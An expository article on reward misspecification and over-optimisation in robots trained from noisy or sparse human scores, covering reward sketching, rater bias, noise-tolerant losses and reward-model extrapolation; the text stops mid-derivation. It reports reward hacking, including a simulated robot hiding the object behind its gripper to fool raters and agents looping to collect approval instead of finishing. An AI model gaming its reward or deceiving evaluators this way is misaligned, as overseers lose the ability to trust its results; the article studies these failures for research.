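# Reward misspecification and over-optimisation in robots trained from noisy or sparse human scores

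## Training a robot from human scores

Reinforcement learning scores the results of a machine's actions with a number, called the reward, and adjusts the machine's behaviour to increase it. In a video game, the reward can be the game's score. A robot arm stacking blocks has no such score, so researchers often get one from people. People watch recordings of the robot and judge them, a neural network called the *reward model* learns to predict their judgements, and the robot trains on the predictions. Because the reward model learns from a limited number of judgements, some of them mistaken, it gives high scores to some behaviour that people would reject, and training tends to find that behaviour.

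In an early example of the whole process, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at DeepMind taught a robot arm to lift and stack blocks, pick up a cloth and plug in a USB key (*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, 2019). In their technique, called reward sketching, a person watches a video of the robot and draws a curve showing how well the task is going.

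### States, actions and return

The arm's controller takes in camera images and joint readings and issues a movement command ten times a second. The *state* is the situation of the robot and its surroundings at one of these moments. Sensors capture only part of the state, although researchers commonly treat the observation as the whole. An *action* is one command, which for this arm sets the gripper's velocity and whether it opens or closes. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the robot uses to choose an action from its observation. A *rollout* is one recorded run of a policy from start to finish. DeepMind's rollouts lasted 200 steps, or 20 seconds, unless a safety stop ended them sooner. An *episode* is either a rollout or a recording of a person steering the arm.

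A reward is a number attached to a single step. The *return* adds up the rewards of a rollout, usually with less weight on later ones:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away (ten seconds for this arm) counts for about 37% of an immediate one. With $\gamma = 1$, all steps count equally. Block positions will vary from day to day, so training aims to maximise the expected return $J(\pi)$, which is the average of $G$ over the rollouts that policy $\pi$ would produce.

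### From demonstration to trial

For each new task, a person first demonstrated it several times by steering the arm with a six-axis mouse or a virtual-reality controller. These episodes gave the reward model examples of success, and they meant the policy did not have to find success by chance. About 15% of the human demonstrations ended in failure.

The demonstrations went into a permanent store with everything else the robot had done, including rollouts of earlier policies, episodes from other tasks, and a large amount of motion from a script that moved the gripper to random places and opened and closed it at random times. The store grew to more than 400 hours. Cabi and colleagues worked mainly with two parts of it, one with coloured rigid objects (37,900 episodes, 193 hours) and one with a ball, a rope and a cloth (36,500 episodes, 191 hours).

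An annotator then dragged a cursor through the video of an episode to sketch a curve between 0 and 1 for perceived progress towards the task, with a band at the top for moments when the robot had achieved the goal. One person could cover hundreds of frames a minute this way. People sketched 894 episodes for lifting a green object, 1,201 for stacking green on red, and 585 for lifting the cloth (about 2.4%, 3.2% and 1.6% of the respective parts of the store). Even for stacking, the sketches cover less than seven of the 193 hours of video.

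The team then fitted a reward model to the sketches. It takes the camera images and joint readings from a single moment and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The team trained it with a ranking loss, relying mainly on how the sketches ordered the frames within an episode rather than on the exact height of the curve. The model then predicted a reward for the new task at every step of every episode in the store, so an episode recorded months earlier for lifting also received rewards for stacking. A fixed amount of sketching could therefore label a store of any size.

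Policy training used only the labelled store, with no robot moving during training, which is called batch or offline reinforcement learning. One network learned to estimate the return from taking a given action in a given state, and the policy network learned to favour actions with higher estimates. Three quarters of each training batch came from the whole store and one quarter from episodes of the target task.

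Finally, the team ran the policy on the real arm, and a human operator judged each attempt. With familiar blocks, it lifted the green one in 80% of trials and stacked it in 60%. With new green objects, the figures were 50% and 40%. Each condition had only ten starting arrangements, so these percentages are coarse. The cloth policy succeeded in 74% of 50 trials. The team added the new rollouts to the stored data, annotators sketched rewards for some of them, and the team repeated the cycle two or three times.

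The policy depended heavily on the reward model. In the same experiments, when the team trained a policy only on episodes of its own task, success fell to zero in almost every condition. The policy needed the tens of thousands of other episodes, and almost none of their rewards had been checked by a person.

### Why the reward has to be learned

An engineer can sometimes write the reward as a formula, which works well in simulation, where the program knows the position of everything. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the limit of this approach with the task of washing a cup. Software can compute the distance to an object from measured positions, but it needs other evidence to judge whether the cup is clean. A real robot often has little more than camera images, and it is hard to write a formula that determines from pixels whether a green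 block rests on a red one when the blocks can be any shape.

Even when the reward can be written as a formula, people tend to get it wrong. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) describes the usual practice as informal trial and error, in which practitioners adjust the reward until the behaviour looks acceptable. The formula also leaves out much of what people want. For laying a table, *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists the arrangement of the cutlery, care with fragile plates, speed, and the comfort of people nearby, which includes not pointing a knife at them.

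Some form of score prediction is hard to avoid, because scoring everything by hand would take too long. The part of the DeepMind store with rigid objects contains seven million steps. At 300 frames a minute, one person would take nearly 400 hours to sketch them all, and the work would start again with each new task. The next policy would also produce rollouts that nobody had scored.

### Forms of judgement and their cost

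A *human score* is a number that a person gives to a moment or to a whole rollout. The simplest is a yes or no for whether the rollout succeeded. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a system from the company Physical Intelligence that folds laundry and makes espresso. It is trained through much the same loop of demonstrations, stored data, offline training and robot trials. People mark each rollout as a success or a failure, and a fixed rule turns the mark into rewards: minus one for every step, zero at the end of a success, and a large penalty at the end of a failure. A network then learns to predict how far any moment is from success.

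Success marks carry little information. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a trade-off in which binary ratings are quick to give, but the robot needs more of them. Success marks also don't record how the robot did the task. In the table-laying experiments of Torne and colleagues, policies trained on success marks learned to put things in the right places but often dropped the plates there.

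Ratings on a scale, such as 1 to 5, give more information per judgement. In a *comparison*, a person instead picks the better of two rollouts. Timing evidence suggests that comparisons are harder for people than ratings, although many researchers assume the opposite. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had 20 people judge clips of simulated robots, each one to two seconds long, and counted 14.03 ratings a minute against 8.7 comparisons. A comparison requires watching two clips, and similar clips take longer to tell apart. The raters chose between only two classes, so the result is weaker evidence about a five-point scale.

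Another limitation of comparisons, noted by both White and colleagues and Kharyal and colleagues, is that a person who sees two bad rollouts can prefer one or call them equal, but cannot say that both are bad. It may also be unclear which rollout is better overall. When Torne and colleagues had a robot plate a slice of toast, one rollout might use the gripper's fingers where it should have used the spatula, and another might use the spatula but drop the toast. They therefore let annotators judge each pair on several criteria that the annotators named themselves. This made each label about 1.85 times faster to collect, because annotators could make several judgements from one viewing. For the toast task, 295 pairs yielded about 1,480 judgements, and the policy trained on them succeeded in 70% of 20 trials. A policy trained on 1,492 overall comparisons succeeded in 10%, and one trained on 295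 overall comparisons never succeeded.

Drawn curves give the most numbers per episode, but estimates of how long they take to draw vary widely. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) estimated that sketching a curve for a 50-step clip from a simulated world takes about 90 seconds. They also reported 500 sketches in eight hours and 200 more in two, which is a minute or less per sketch. Both rates are far slower than the hundreds of frames a minute at DeepMind. Curves also suit only some tasks. Cabi and colleagues expected them to be difficult to use where speed matters or the motion repeats, as in walking, because progress towards a goal is then hard to draw.

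In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and two kinds of description. The best form of feedback differed between simulated tasks, even when the feedback contained no errors.

### What the reward model can get wrong

The *true reward* is the measure of what people want from the robot. Nobody can observe it directly. Kharyal and colleagues write it as $r^*$, a function in the person's head, and write the reward model as $\hat{r}$. This is an idealisation, and probably a generous one, because the annotators in the toast experiment used 41 different labels for their criteria, and no single number may sum them up. The concept is still needed to define what it means for a reward model to be wrong.

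*Reward misspecification* is any difference between the reward model and the true reward that changes which behaviour is favoured. For example, a reward model is misspecified if it gives a high reward to a block that leans against its neighbour, but not if it only doubles every reward, since the same policies still score highest. Almost any reward model is misspecified somewhere. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) cites an earlier finding that a substitute reward is safe from exploitation only if it equals the true reward up to scaling, and rejects that standard as far too strict to be useful.

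What matters in practice is how training responds to the difference. *Over-optimisation* means optimising a policy against the reward model until predicted reward rises at the expense of the true reward or of something people care about. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a narrower test, under the name reward hacking. It supposes a substitute reward that does correlate with the true one on the behaviour of a starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and asks whether the trained policy ends up worse than the start:

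$$J(\pi, R_{\mathrm{true}}) < J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}, R_{\mathrm{true}})$$

The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were unrelated to the task from the start, and the threshold excludes policies that improved but fell short of the best. The wider definition is safer for robots, because a success rate can rise while a particular kind of failure becomes more common. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this in *CriticHack* when they trained policies against learned visual rewards.

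*Coverage* is how much of a policy's possible behaviour the scored data represents. It depends on the policy as well as the data. *Correlated Proxies* notes that the expected return is, in effect, an average of the reward over the states and actions the policy visits. When the policy changes, the average is taken over different states, perhaps ones that no annotator has seen. A small workspace makes coverage easier. For the USB task, DeepMind's arm could move only within a box of 8 by 8 by 15 centimetres, and it passed 80% success within eight hours with 100 sketched demonstrations and about 65 further sketches.

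The reward model can therefore go wrong because scores are wrong or because they are missing. A wrong score is a mistake about something a person saw, such as a curve that reaches the success band before the gripper has let go. More careful annotators, or several annotators per episode, can reduce such mistakes, but they don't help with behaviour that nobody scored, where the model has to extrapolate from scored behaviour that looks similar.

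That gap would remain even with perfect scores. Kharyal and colleagues prove a version of this for ratings, assuming that the person never errs and that the network can represent $r^*$. The ratings then narrow the candidates only to the reward functions that put every rated rollout in the right order by class. These include the true reward and others that agree with it on every rated rollout but may disagree elsewhere. Distinguishing between them requires new data or an extra assumption.

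Once the policy is training, the source of a reward error is no longer visible. In DeepMind's pipeline, the labelling step assigned predicted rewards to all the stored data, and the return used these predictions rather than the annotator's curves or idea of a good stack. If the model outputs 0.9 for an empty gripper hovering above the red block, the policy trains on 0.9. Gao and colleagues also warn that accuracy on existing records does not make a reward reliable once optimisation drives the policy into new states.

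## Errors in human scores and how the reward model absorbs them

Some errors in human scores shrink as people score more behaviour, while others stay the same size however many scores there are. To tell them apart, write the score that person $i$ gives to a moment or rollout $x$ as a sum:

$$h_i(x) = a_i + b_i\, r^*(x) + \beta_i(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here $r^*(x)$ is the true reward. The offset $a_i$ is how generous the person is overall, and the scale $b_i$ is how far apart the person scores good and bad behaviour. The bias $\beta_i(x)$ is a mistake that recurs whenever the person judges behaviour like $x$, such as crediting a grasp that only looks firm. The random error $\varepsilon$, such as a slip of the cursor, changes from one score to the next and averages to zero. Real scoring is more complicated than this, but each part of the sum responds differently to more data.

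### Offset and scale

If one person scores everything and all rollouts last equally long, offset and scale don't change which policies rank highest. They cause errors when a team pools scores from several people. Suppose two rollouts deserve 0.4 and 0.8. One annotator gives those scores, and another, who uses only half the range, gives 0.2 and 0.4. The network then has the same target, 0.4, for the worse rollout as scored by the first annotator and the better rollout as scored by the second. Collecting more scores from the same two people won't average out this conflict, but it lets the team estimate each person's offset and scale and correct for them, provided someone recorded who gave which score.

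Cabi and colleagues had annotators sketch reward curves for each episode. The annotators largely agreed on which moments were better than others, but often disagreed on the overall scale of the curve, so the team trained its reward model mainly on how the frames ranked.

Ratings vary between people and over time. Kharyal and colleagues asked eight people to rate clips of a simulated reaching arm, a simulated one-legged hopper, or both, and let them choose how many classes to use. They chose between 4 and 12. Counting from 0, a rating of 3 was the best mark from a person with four classes but a below-average one from a person with twelve. One person's standards can also change, because behaviour that looked good early in training looks poor once the robot has improved. In their experiments with simulated raters, Kharyal and colleagues allowed for this by starting with fine distinctions between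 bad rollouts, then merging those classes and adding new ones at the top as the policy improved.

### Random error

Averaging 25 independent scores of one rollout reduces the random error to a fifth of that of a single score. People rarely score a rollout 25 times, but a network averages in a similar way when it fits one smooth function to many scores of similar moments. This works where scores are dense. If a region of behaviour has only one score, nearly all of that score's error passes into the prediction, and optimisation tends to find the regions where such errors make the predicted reward too high.

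For comparisons, random error means picking the wrong rollout. Most methods fit comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two predicted returns into a probability that a person prefers rollout A to rollout B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat{G}(A) - \hat{G}(B))}}$$

Suppose people pick the worse rollout at random in a fraction $p$ of cases. With unlimited data, the fitted reward difference for a clear-cut pair converges to $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which is 2.2 for 10% errors, 1.4 for 20% and 0.4 for 40%. The errors shrink the difference, but the better rollout still gets the higher reward as long as $p$ is below one half.

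Wrong labels do more harm when there are few comparisons. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, used datasets of only 100 to 500 labelled pairs and noted how strongly a single wrong label affects a Bradley–Terry model. If the model already scores the better rollout higher by $d$, a wrong label on that pair produces a gradient on the score difference $e^d$ times as large as a correct label would, or about 20 times as large for $d = 3$. A large network trained on a few hundred labels can therefore memorise the mistake.

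### Contradictions that may not be errors

In simulation, researchers usually measure human error by checking people's judgements against the simulator's own reward formula. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* for two datasets of human comparisons on a task in which Adroit, a simulated robot hand, turns a pen. People's choices contradicted the formula in 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in the other.

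Yang and colleagues call these annotations exceptionally noisy, but random error alone should not take the rate above 50%, since coin tosses would contradict the formula half the time. Chance may explain part of the excess. If the datasets had 100 pairs, the low end of the range Rajaram and colleagues give, 60% would be two standard errors above 50%, and 55% only one. If chance doesn't explain all of the excess, people must have been judging by something that the formula leaves out or counts the other way. A clip that ends with the pen nearly in place might look better than one that collected more reward along the way.

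Kharyal and colleagues found a similar mismatch but interpreted it in the opposite way. Their raters often gave different ratings to rollouts with almost the same simulator reward, which they treat as a sign that human ratings capture preferences missing from the reward formula. An engineer wrote that formula, so a rating that contradicts it is not necessarily a mistake. The contradiction rate can't be used to tell which interpretation is right. A better test would be to show people the same pairs again some weeks later. Choices that change at random are errors, while stable choices that other people share reflect either a real preference or a common illusion.

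The performance of the trained policies doesn't settle the matter either. On the pen task, the method of Yang and colleagues reached returns of 70 and 89, which seem far too high for labels no more accurate than coin tosses. When they flipped close to half of the labels for a simulated four-legged robot, every method they tried performed worse. However, their training for the pen task also included a term for imitating the recorded actions, and Rajaram and colleagues got similar returns from all the methods they compared on the Adroit tasks. The policies may therefore have learned mostly from the recordings and little from the comparisons.

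Good measurements of errors in human scores are scarce. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of work on learning from preferences between 2012 and 2024 that found fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with people other than their authors. Rajaram and colleagues take 5% to 38% as the realistic range for labelling error rates and cite 25% disagreement between labellers, but these figures come from research on language models. Judging a robot's movements may be easier or harder than judging text.

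### Generous scores and endless loops

Bias in human scores does not average out. If people tend to score a certain behaviour too highly, a thousand scores only make the network predict the inflated score more consistently.

The best-documented error is that people score too generously. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone examined the records of 46 people who had pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval to train software agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill. All but one of the 46 gave more positive reward than negative. In an earlier experiment they cite, 16 of 18 people did so even in the first quarter of training, when the agent was usually at its worst.

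People seem to give robots more approval than disapproval. A pilot study in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy, half of them clear failures. People gave 1.71 positive signals for each negative one when the robot had a plain face, and 2.65 when it had a cute one, though the difference between the faces could be chance ($p = 0.061$).

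This matters because a policy can collect approval by never finishing. Knox and Stone call the problem *positive circuits*: if some loop of behaviour earns positive reward on each pass, and reaching the goal ends the episode, an agent that values the future enough will keep looping. Take a constant bias of 0.1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99. Looping forever is worth

$$\frac{0.1}{1 - 0.99} = 10$$

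Finishing after 20 steps for a final reward of 1 is worth

$$0.1 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{20}}{1 - 0.99} + 0.99^{20} \times 1 \approx 1.82 + 0.82 \approx 2.6$$

The best policy under these rewards therefore avoids the goal. A shorter route would not help. For a constant bias $\beta$ and a final reward $R$, finishing beats looping only if

$$R > \frac{\beta}{1 - \gamma}$$

and the number of steps to the goal drops out. Here the final reward would have to exceed 10. With $\gamma = 1$, no finite reward is large enough. In the error model, a constant bias is the same thing as an offset, so an offset is harmless only while the policy has no control over how long it goes on collecting it.

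Knox and Stone tested this with 19 reward models, each learned from a different person's training of the hill-climbing car. With $\gamma = 1$, all 19 led to the worst possible performance, and with $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 did. The agents typically drove well at first and then deteriorated quickly. Over the whole range of discount factors, predicted human reward rose as task performance fell. Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models, and each went round in circles. However, the people had trained agents that considered only immediate reward, and they might have rewarded a more far-sighted agent differently. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) removed this weakness by having people train an agent in a small maze with the same discount factor that the agent used for planning. Of these trainers, 86.6% still created positive circuits.

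One remedy is to discount the future heavily. In the example, finishing becomes the better option once $\gamma$ falls below 0.9. Knox and Stone noticed that earlier researchers had mostly chosen values between 0.7 and 0.9, or even 0, without remarking on the pattern. But with heavy discounting, the robot hardly responds to its goal. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward 20 steps away counts for 12% of an immediate one, and at 0.75 for 0.3%. People then have to approve or disapprove of individual moves, and the robot learns the route they prefer. If something blocks that route, the robot can't use the goal to find another.

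The 2014 study found that making the task continuous is a remedy with fewer drawbacks. When the agent reaches the goal, it returns to the start and continues, and later rewards still count towards its earlier choices. In the example, the agent now collects the bias of 0.1 whatever it does, and finishing every 20 steps adds repeated final rewards. Finishing is then worth about 14.5, while looping is still worth 10. In the maze, agents with $\gamma = 0.99$ learned well this way and coped better with changes to the maze than short-sighted agents did.

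It is difficult to use on a robot for two reasons. First, the agent in the maze could recompute the value of all 30 squares many times between moves, which is impossible for a robot with cameras. When Knox and Stone used an agent that mainly updated the states near its current position, as many practical algorithms do, generous rewards caused problems again even in the continuous task. Second, the arithmetic depends on the bias being the same everywhere. If people give 0.3 a step to a gripper hovering over the block because it looks promising, hovering is worth 30 and is again the highest-valued behaviour.

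Another option, which Physical Intelligence uses, is to have people mark only success or failure, though this loses their judgement of how the robot did the task. A fixed penalty for each step then discourages looping. It also penalises slow attempts, and a policy could reduce its total step penalty by failing early, so the company's rule needs its large penalty for failure.

Eggers and colleagues tried changing the feedback itself. Their program tracks how often a person approves of bad actions and, if this happens too often, randomly turns some of the approval into disapproval. In a small grid game with overly positive feedback, this gave higher returns than the unmodified method, although the test was very small. The main problem is that the program uses the game's own reward to decide which actions are bad, and a team that had such a reward for its robot would not need people to score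 it.

DeepMind's block-stacking setup avoids the simplest version of the problem because its rollouts do not end at success. The policy keeps receiving reward after it finishes the stack, so it never loses reward by finishing early.

### When the robot deceives the rater

Bias can come from a person's generosity, but it can also come from what the person is able to see, in which case the robot's own behaviour can produce it. In the best-known example, from OpenAI's 2017 work on learning from human comparisons, people judged videos of a simulated robot being trained to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. The researchers addressed this by adding thick lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

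The people in this experiment correctly reported what they saw. More annotators watching the same video would have made the same mistake, so high agreement between them does not rule it out. Good results on held-out scores (scores kept back from training to test the reward model) do not rule it out either, because those scores contain the same illusion. The bias may also be missing from the early data, because a policy that moves at random seldom hides the object. The trick becomes common only after training starts to reward it.

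Adding a different source of information helps. A second camera would have shown the gap between gripper and object, and a force reading from the gripper might have too. DeepMind's arm had three cameras around its cage, three on its wrist, and a force sensor. But each additional view takes more of the annotator's time, and a policy may still exploit something that none of the views show.

### Losses that tolerate noise

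A loss is the number that training tries to make small, and the choice of loss determines which errors in the scores the reward model reproduces. Cabi and colleagues used two *hinge losses*. A hinge loss is zero as long as a condition holds and grows in proportion to the violation when it does not. The ranking loss looks at two frames of the same episode. If the annotator's curve is more than 0.2 higher at frame $q$ than at frame $t$, the prediction for $q$ should be at least 0.1 higher:

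$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\{0,\ \hat{r}(x_t) - \hat{r}(x_q) + 0.1\}$$

The success loss applies to single frames. It penalises predictions below 0.9 where the curve is above 0.85, which counts as success, and predictions above 0.7 where the curve is below 0.85. The total loss is the ranking loss plus ten times the success loss.

Wobbles in the curve smaller than 0.2 do not affect the ranking loss, and neither does an offset, because both frames come from the same curve. The loss is only partly robust to errors in scale. If an annotator draws a rise of 0.3 as 0.15, the rise falls below the 0.2 threshold and adds no ranking information.

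The loss is most sensitive to scoring errors in the success band. If a curve enters the band while the gripper is still holding the block, and the model correctly predicts only 0.6 for that frame, the loss is $10 \times 0.3 = 3$. Giving two frames the same prediction when one should be higher adds only 0.1. A premature success mark therefore pushes the model strongly toward overestimating the reward. Cabi and colleagues could not simply drop the success-band term, because no other part of the loss puts different episodes on a common scale.

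Kharyal and colleagues do something similar for ratings. Their *ranking mean squared error* takes one rollout from each rating class, predicts the return of each, ranks the predictions and compares the ranks with the ratings. If three rollouts have ratings 1, 2 and 0 and the predictions rank them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is

$$\frac{(0-1)^2 + (2-2)^2 + (1-0)^2}{3} \approx 0.67$$

Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next and so provide no useful gradient for training, so the method uses a smoothed version that changes gradually. Only the order of the classes matters, not how much better a person's 3 is than their 2. An older method by White and colleagues sets fixed boundaries between the classes and pulls all rollouts in a class towards the middle of its range, which can exclude the true reward even when every rating is correct.

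With the eight human raters, the ranking loss led to faster learning and higher returns than the older method on both robots, and its results were only slightly worse than with error-free simulated ratings. But the sampling gives more weight to rollouts in small classes. Some raters put only one rollout in a class, which then appears in every draw, while a rollout in a class of 40 appears in one draw out of 40. If the single rollout is misclassified, that error has 40 times the influence of an error in the larger class.

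Another approach models the person explicitly. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, showed people two robot paths and a slider running from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. They assumed that the slider position is proportional to the difference in reward until that difference reaches a saturation point, which varies by person, and that beyond this point the person pushes the slider all the way. If the largest possible difference is 10, a person who saturates at 70% of it marks a difference of 3.5 as 0.5, while one who saturates only at the maximum marks it as 0.35. The method assumes normally distributed noise in the slider position and learns each person's scale by estimating the saturation point together with the reward. The offset cancels out because every answer compares two paths.

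Wilde and colleagues proved that, without noise, the worst-case error from slider answers is never larger than from plain choices between the same paths. Their two user studies with a real robot serving drinks also favoured the slider. Their noise term probably covers too much, though, because it includes both slips of the hand and preferences about things missing from the robot's list of features. If a customer dislikes the arm passing over the stove and the list has no feature for that, the error is in the same direction every time, so averaging won't remove it.

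Rajaram and colleagues go further and discard the pairing of rollouts. Their method, SARA, puts all the rollouts that won a comparison in one set and all the losers in another. It randomly splits each set in half, and a network condenses each half into a single vector. Training makes the vectors of the two winning halves similar to each other and different from those of the losing halves, with a new random split on every pass through the data. After training, the network condenses all the winners into one summary vector. A rollout's reward is how closely its own vector matches the direction of this summary vector. A bad rollout that won by mistake has little in common with the other winners, so it should hardly affect the summary.

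To test this, they randomly flipped some of the human comparisons for simulated robots. The table shows average returns on three of the six tasks, next to those of the Preference Transformer, a reward model that uses Bradley–Terry.

| Task and recorded data | Reward model | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mixed quality | Preference Transformer | 74.5 | 86.3 | 49.8 | 58.7 |
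| Hopper, mixed quality | SARA | 84.7 | 83.7 | 82.9 | 65.8 |
| Hopper, partly expert | Preference Transformer | 89.6 | 78.5 | 68.1 | 53.1 |
| Hopper, partly expert | SARA | 80.5 | 85.0 | 85.2 | 83.4 |
| Kitchen arm, mixed tasks | Preference Transformer | 53.3 | 53.4 | 44.7 | 49.5 |
| Kitchen arm, mixed tasks | SARA | 50.5 | 50.3 | 49.0 | 42.7 |

SARA had the higher return in 16 of the 24 combinations of task and error rate, and its average across all 24 was 5.5 points higher. Much of this advantage seems to come from the set summaries. When the team kept contrastive training but applied it to single rollouts and fitted the reward with Bradley–Terry, the return on the mixed-quality hopper data with 20% flipped labels fell from 83 to 64. The comparison model did better with clean labels and many expert recordings, and Rajaram and colleagues do not recommend replacing it in that case.

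The returns are a rough measure of reward quality, because results varied a lot between training runs and, on the partly expert hopper data, training with the simulator's true reward gave only 80.8, less than the Preference Transformer got from clean labels. The correlation between the predicted rewards and the simulator's is a more direct measure. For a walking robot with partly expert data, SARA's correlation fell from 0.84 with the original labels to 0.51 with 40% of them flipped, while the Preference Transformer's fell from 0.50 to −0.14.

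All of these flips were random, and a consensus can correct random errors. But if most annotators are fooled by a gripper held in front of the camera, the consensus will include their mistake, and SARA would reward rollouts that resemble the trick. A simpler defence that Rajaram and colleagues tested has the same weakness. In each training step, it discards up to 30% of the comparisons, choosing those that fit the model worst. This removes many wrong labels, but it can also remove a correct label about a rare failure, which may fit the model just as badly.

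### Fitting scores or differences between scores

A team that has numerical scores can fit the reward model to the scores themselves or to the differences between them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, worked out when each is better. In their setting, each context $c$ comes with several scored behaviours $y$. For a robot, the context could be one starting arrangement of the blocks, scored by one person in one session, and the behaviours could be the rollouts that begin there. They assume that the average score has two parts:

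$$r(c, y) = f(c, y) + g(c)$$

The reward model can represent $f$, which determines which behaviour is best. The other part, $g$, is a disturbance that raises or lowers all scores in a context equally, such as the mood of an annotator that day. It can take any form, and the model may be unable to represent it. Subtracting two scores from the same context removes it:

$$r(c, y) - r(c, y') = f(c, y) - f(c, y')$$

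A model fitted directly to the scores must also account for $g$, and if it can't, it may distort $f$. Lee and colleagues prove error bounds for fitting scores and for fitting differences. Only the bound for fitting scores contains a term for this mismatch that does not shrink with more data.

Subtraction also throws information away. If all the rollouts from one arrangement are about equally bad, their differences are mostly random error. The scores themselves would still show that these rollouts are worse than those from another arrangement, and the model could learn from that contrast. Lee and colleagues find that neither method is always better for models that are linear in a fixed set of features. Fitting scores can be better when the disturbance is small and informative pairs are rare.

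They demonstrated this with an artificial problem that had 200 contexts and eight scored actions in each. Only one property of an action mattered, and each action in the data had the less common version of that property with a set probability. At a probability of 2%, only about 15% of contexts would contain both versions, so most score differences carry no information about the property. Without any disturbance, fitting scores gave better decisions than fitting differences in every repetition, at every non-zero probability tested. As the disturbance grew, fitting differences became the better method.

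There is no corresponding experiment with robots. The closest evidence is from language models, where Lee and colleagues trained simple scorers to choose between responses to a prompt. Differences gave clearly better choices for all three sources of scores when each prompt had at least 64 scored responses. With 512, they reduced the average loss from bad choices by 10% to 24%. Robot teams will seldom have 64 scored rollouts from the same starting arrangement, so the choice between differences and the scores themselves is more likely to depend on their circumstances. If several people score the data and each sees both good and bad rollouts from an arrangement, differences are probably better. With one consistent annotator and a policy that still fails almost everywhere, the scores themselves are likely to be more useful.

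Subtracting one score from the other removes only what the two scores share. If different people scored the two rollouts, their offsets remain in the difference. A person's scale also remains, because it stretches differences as much as scores. If one rollout only looks like a grasp, all of its undeserved credit remains too.

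## False high rewards in states nobody scored

In states unlike any that people have scored, a reward model still outputs a number, and nothing marks that number as a guess.

### A one-dimensional picture

Suppose a gripper moves along a rail 100 cm long and should stop at 60 cm. The true reward rises evenly from 0 at the start of the rail to 1 at the target, then falls at the same rate. People score dozens of recordings, but in all of them the gripper stays between 0 and 60 cm. A reward model can fit all these scores with a straight line that keeps rising past the target. At the far end of the rail, it then predicts a reward of 1.67, where the true reward is 0.33. A policy trained on this model drives the gripper past the target to the end of the rail.

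Xu and Denil (2019) drew a similar graph in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, with the predicted reward far above the true reward across a wide range of states without scores. They call this a *reward delusion*, meaning a region of states where the reward model predicts high reward for undesired behaviour.

Many networks continue lines in this way because they are built from ReLUs, units that add up their weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Within the scored range, units switch on and off at different points, which lets the network's output bend to follow the scores. Far enough outside that range, no more units switch, so the sum of the active ones is a straight line.

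Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that this happens almost as soon as the network leaves its training data. Along directions away from the origin, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in the predictions. For very wide two-layer networks, they proved that the slope approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/distance. Such a network can extrapolate correctly only if the true function is nearly straight in each direction. Even for a linear function, their guarantee requires training data in all directions. In the rail example, the true reward bends at the target and no scores come from beyond it.

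Reward models that classify states as success or failure have a related problem. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU classifiers almost always give confident answers far from their data. Newer networks often use smoother units such as the GELU. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a GELU network whose predictions diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU flattens out on one side.

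Networks that read camera images often behave differently. Kang, Setlur and colleagues tested image and text networks on eight datasets in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023). As inputs became less like the training data, predictions usually drifted towards the constant that best fitted the training labels. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in later layers, so the network's built-in constants dominated the output.

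For a reward model that minimises squared error on scores, the constant that predictions drift towards on unfamiliar inputs is the average score. This drift makes extreme predictions rarer, but an average reward can still be too high. If the average score is 0.6 and the policy's real attempts at the task earn 0.3, an unrecognisable camera image earns twice as much as an attempt. Training on comparisons leaves the constant undetermined, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change how any two compare. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions to the drift, including images altered to mislead the network. Policy training resembles a search for such images, because it keeps whatever behaviour raises the predicted reward.

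### Many reward functions for the same scores

On the rail, thousands more scores between 0 and 60 cm would not distinguish a reward that peaks at the target from one that keeps rising past it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much ambiguity about the reward remains even with unlimited data.

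For comparisons, their results are fairly reassuring. Suppose people compare every possible pair of clips many times, and their errors follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. How often they choose each clip then determines the reward of every step that can physically occur. If people compare only complete rollouts from the usual starting states, the reward may also contain an extra term that pays the robot for entering some states and charges it for leaving them:

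$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

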